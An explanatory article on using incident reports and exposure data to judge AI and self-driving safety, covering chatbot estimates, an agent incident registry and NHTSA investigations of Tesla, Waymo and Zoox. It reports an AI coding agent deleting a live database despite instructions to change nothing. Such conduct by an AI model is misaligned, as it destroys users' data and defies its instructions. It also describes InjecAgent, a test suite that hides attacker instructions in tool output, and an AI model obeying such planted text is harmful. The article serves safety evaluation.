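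These weights probably misstate the uncertainty. The simulation varies harm and exposure independently, but the harm estimate is the exposure estimate multiplied by the rate of undesirable replies. If the number of users is 50% too high, both estimates are too, and their ratio stays the same. The finding that chatbots became safer per conversation therefore depends almost entirely on OpenAI's tests of its own models. Those tests used "challenging" conversations, so ordinary ones may have had fewer undesirable replies, in which case the totals of 2.4 and 4 million are too high. Companion apps popular with teenagers may not have improved as quickly as ChatGPT.

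The example gives decent evidence that ChatGPT's default model handled these conversations better over time, while many more people were having them. It doesn't show whether fewer users per million hurt themselves, because the risk event is a bad reply rather than an injury.

### Crashes per million miles

Self-driving cars are a better case because the harm and exposure figures come from different sources. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, requires companies to report certain crashes. Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 relevant crashes of automated vehicles in NHTSA's records for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025. They estimate that these vehicles drove 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. Crashes nearly doubled, but the rate fell from 9.4 to about 5.4 crashes per million miles.

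The 2025 mileage is a rough estimate. Mengesha and colleagues scaled up figures from Waymo, the largest robotaxi company, using two estimates of its share of all automated miles, 49% and 68%. With either share alone, the 2025 rate would be between about 4.4 and 7.5, so the fall doesn't depend on which share is right.

A large denominator can also make harm look trivial. When NHTSA closed an investigation of Tesla's Summon feature, which moves parked cars, it said that "a fraction of 1%" of millions of sessions led to an incident, according to Electrek. A tenth of 1% of two million sessions would be 2,000 incidents.

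Deliberate harm often has no usable denominator, because attackers don't report their attempts. Mengesha and colleagues looked at data breaches caused by AI-enabled attacks on large financial companies. In the best available dataset, breaches at large companies fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches in the whole sector rose from 927 to 1,300. They abstained from drawing a conclusion about the trend, which seems right, because the fall probably reflects noise and changes in who contributed data.

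### What the registry's percentages measure

Researchers who have no exposure data can still calculate shares within their own collection, but those shares depend on which sources publish incidents. In the Agent Incident Registry, Kumar and colleagues found realized harm in 81 of the 336 records in which a generative AI system acted, or 24%. The largest source, a security research website, supplied 75 of the 336 records, none of which involved realized harm. The share rises to 31% without that website and to 40% (67 of 166) without the ten largest sources. Kumar and colleagues don't offer 40% as a correction, because the remaining records are no better a sample of deployed agents than the full set.

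The apparent link between autonomy and harm in the registry looks different when the records are separated by how the events became known. Without that separation, the share of records with realized harm is 8% for assistants and 54% for fully autonomous agents.

| Autonomy | All records with realized harm | Attacks in the wild and failures without an attacker | Vulnerability disclosures and research demonstrations |
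|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 7 of 83 (8%) | 6 of 7 | 1 of 76 |
| Needs approval for key actions | 2 of 25 (8%) | 2 of 2 | 0 of 23 |
| Semi-autonomous | 40 of 169 (24%) | 40 of 52 | 0 of 117 |
| Fully autonomous | 32 of 59 (54%) | 30 of 33 | 2 of 26 |

Events in the field usually involved harm at every level of autonomy, and disclosures and demonstrations almost never did. Fully autonomous agents have a high overall share of records involving harm mainly because more than half of their records come from the field, compared with 7 of 83 for assistants. Autonomy is therefore confounded with the type of record, meaning that the two vary together and the type of record also affects the share involving harm. In a separate calculation on the full catalog, Kumar and colleagues gave every level the same mix of disclosure routes, and the shares were 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%.

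This doesn't prove that autonomy is harmless. If more autonomous agents do fail harmfully more often, the extra failures would appear as extra field records, and equalizing the mix would remove that effect. To find out whether they do, researchers would need to know how many agents at each level of autonomy were in use and how many failed.

### Using reports without rates

Coded reports have several uses that don't require a rate. One well-supported case is enough to show that a mechanism exists. According to Electrek, the Summon investigation found at least two crashes in which snow had blocked the car's cameras and the system failed to detect the blockage. An engineer can fix that without knowing how often it happens. Someone designing a coding agent can likewise search reports of past deletions by what access the agent had, and read how each one happened.

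To find gaps in tests, Kumar and colleagues compared the registry with InjecAgent, a test suite for agents that use tools. Its 1,054 cases combine 17 ordinary tools with 62 attacks, and each case hides an attacker's instruction in the text a tool returns. They treated each simulated tool as a stand-in for a real product and found that the cases cover three of the registry's 12 kinds of system: workplace assistants, browser agents and coding agents.

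The more important gap concerns what triggers the failure. InjecAgent was designed to test one kind of attack, and none of its cases resembles the registry's 92 failures without an attacker, nearly all of which did real harm. A good score is not evidence of general safety, because an agent could pass the whole suite and still delete a customer's database when no one is attacking it.

To cover the gap, Kumar and colleagues suggest tests that vary the agent's workload, permissions and chances of recovery without any hostile text. A tester could base one on the Replit deletion by giving an agent a draft that shares a database with a live app, telling the agent to change nothing, making a query come back empty, and checking whether the records survive. The registry shows only that such a test is missing, and its record counts can't determine which missing test matters most.

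Reports can also help a regulator choose what to investigate. NHTSA's *Unexpected ADS behavior* (2024) describes how 22 reports about Waymo's robotaxis led to an investigation. The reports included collisions with gates and chains, collisions with parked vehicles, and apparent failures to obey traffic signals and signs. NHTSA opened a later investigation after a single report that a Waymo vehicle had driven around a school bus that was letting children off. Waymo's fleet was covering about two million miles a week, so NHTSA judged it very likely that similar incidents had already happened. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* later listed 12 traffic citations for the behavior.

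Opening an investigation doesn't establish a defect. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that NHTSA ended the investigation after four years because it had found little evidence of a hazard.

### When a recurring factor counts as a cause

Suppose that 60 of 100 coded database deletions involved a database shared between drafts and the live app. Whether sharing is linked to deletions depends on how common shared databases are. If 60% of all comparable projects have one, those projects lost data no more often than the others. If only 20% do, they lost data six times as often. Incident reports alone can't show which is true because they leave out the projects where nothing went wrong. Someone has to get a comparison group from vendors or a survey, and check that failures were equally likely to become public with and without a shared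 database. Even then, the real cause could be something that goes along with sharing, such as inexperienced users.

Logs can establish what happened in a single case. In June 2026 a Tesla crashed into a house and killed a woman inside. Federal investigators said the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, according to the Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026). A coder who had blamed the software because of early suspicions would have had to recode the incident.

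A third kind of evidence is a drop in failures per use after a company removes a suspected factor. If this happens, the factor was probably a cause. The evidence is weaker if the company changed several things at once, or if it acted after an unusually bad month, since the next month would probably have been better anyway. The company can address both problems by giving the fix to some users before others and comparing the two groups.

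### From 956 crash reports to a recall

NHTSA used logs and comparisons when it investigated Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires constant driver supervision. The investigation started with crashes into emergency vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), investigators then reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use and sorted them by type.

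| Type | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Front of the car hit something in its path | 211 |
| Car lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 |
| Driver accidentally switched off automatic steering, but cruise control stayed on | 111 |
| Crash involved a test version of Full Self-Driving | 75 |
| Other | 37 |
| Excluded: another vehicle was at fault | 165 |
| Excluded: cause indeterminate | 131 |
| Excluded: unrelated to Autopilot, or Autopilot not fully engaged | 81 |

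The three exclusions add up to 377 crashes, nearly two fifths of the total, so counting the original allegations as Autopilot failures would have been badly wrong.

Investigators studied video, data logs and other records in depth for 446 of the crashes. For the other 510, they relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts and had video and logs for only some. When they lacked video and logs, they rated their confidence in their assessment based on which records Tesla said it had.

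Investigators used the logs to explain the pattern. In 109 of the frontal crashes, they could measure how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard, and in 59 of those it was at least five seconds. In 82% of the 135 incidents with data on drivers' reactions, the driver braked less than a second before the crash or not at all.

Where a coder could have entered only "driver inattention", NHTSA also asked why drivers were inattentive. It compared Autopilot's design with those of other companies' systems rather than simply comparing crash rates, because Tesla's cars transmit data about some crashes automatically, while most of its competitors mainly wait for customers to file claims. Autopilot switched off its steering when a driver tried to adjust the wheel, which could discourage drivers from taking part in the steering. The other systems tested allowed such adjustments.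 NHTSA concluded that Tesla had combined weak checks on drivers' attention with few limits on where they could use the system.

After meetings with NHTSA, Tesla filed a recall of about two million vehicles in December 2023. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) describes the remedy and gives a first count of crashes in vehicles that had received it. The table matches the remedy and the crash count to the three main crash types.

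| Crash type | Most relevant change | Before the recall | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit something in its path | Stricter attention checks, larger alerts, one-week suspension for repeated inattention | 211 (45%) | 9 (45%) |
| Lost grip | None in the recall; Tesla released a separate update | 145 (31%) | 6 (30%) |
| Steering switched off by accident | Optional setting that makes cruise control switch off too | 111 (24%) | 5 (25%) |

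### Whether the fixes worked

*Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) describes the new inquiry that NHTSA opened in April 2024 because of the 20 crashes. NHTSA's testers had covered the cabin camera and found that the remedy made no difference to when the warnings began. The setting for accidental steering changes was off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers could change it while driving.

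The mix of crash types barely changed, so nothing suggests that the remedy helped with one type more than another, though 20 crashes are too few to be sure. The mix also cannot show whether the remedy reduced crashes overall, because preventing half the crashes of every type would leave it unchanged. NHTSA needed exposure figures to judge its recall, so it asked Tesla for the miles driven each week with Autopilot in use, with and without the remedy.

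NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) covers an investigation of Zoox, a robotaxi company with 258 vehicles, after crash reports described sudden braking. Investigators obtained data on every time the software had braked harder than set thresholds, and found that hard braking had contributed to four collisions, three of which caused injuries. Zoox finished updating its software in November 2024 and filed a recall in March 2025. Its data showed that the update had resolved the hard braking, and NHTSA closed the case.

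Four collisions were too few to show whether the update worked, since a few months without a fifth would prove little. Hard braking usually harms nobody and happens far more often than collisions, so a change in its rate is much easier to detect. The main weakness is that the data came from Zoox, and the summary doesn't include the numbers.

Incident reports may contribute little even to a successful fix. Waymo recalled software after its vehicles hit gates and chains, but its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) states that the company had already identified the problem and was working on updates when NHTSA's investigation began. Reuters' *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025) reports that NHTSA then closed the investigation without further action.

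Waymo's fix for school buses went less well. The company finished installing it in November 2025, and a year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles because most of the incidents had happened after that installation, according to CBT News. The fix may still have lowered the rate of incidents, because the known citations before it spanned less than two months and a much longer period afterwards could contain more incidents even at a lower rate. But the later incidents show, even without a rate, that the fix was incomplete.
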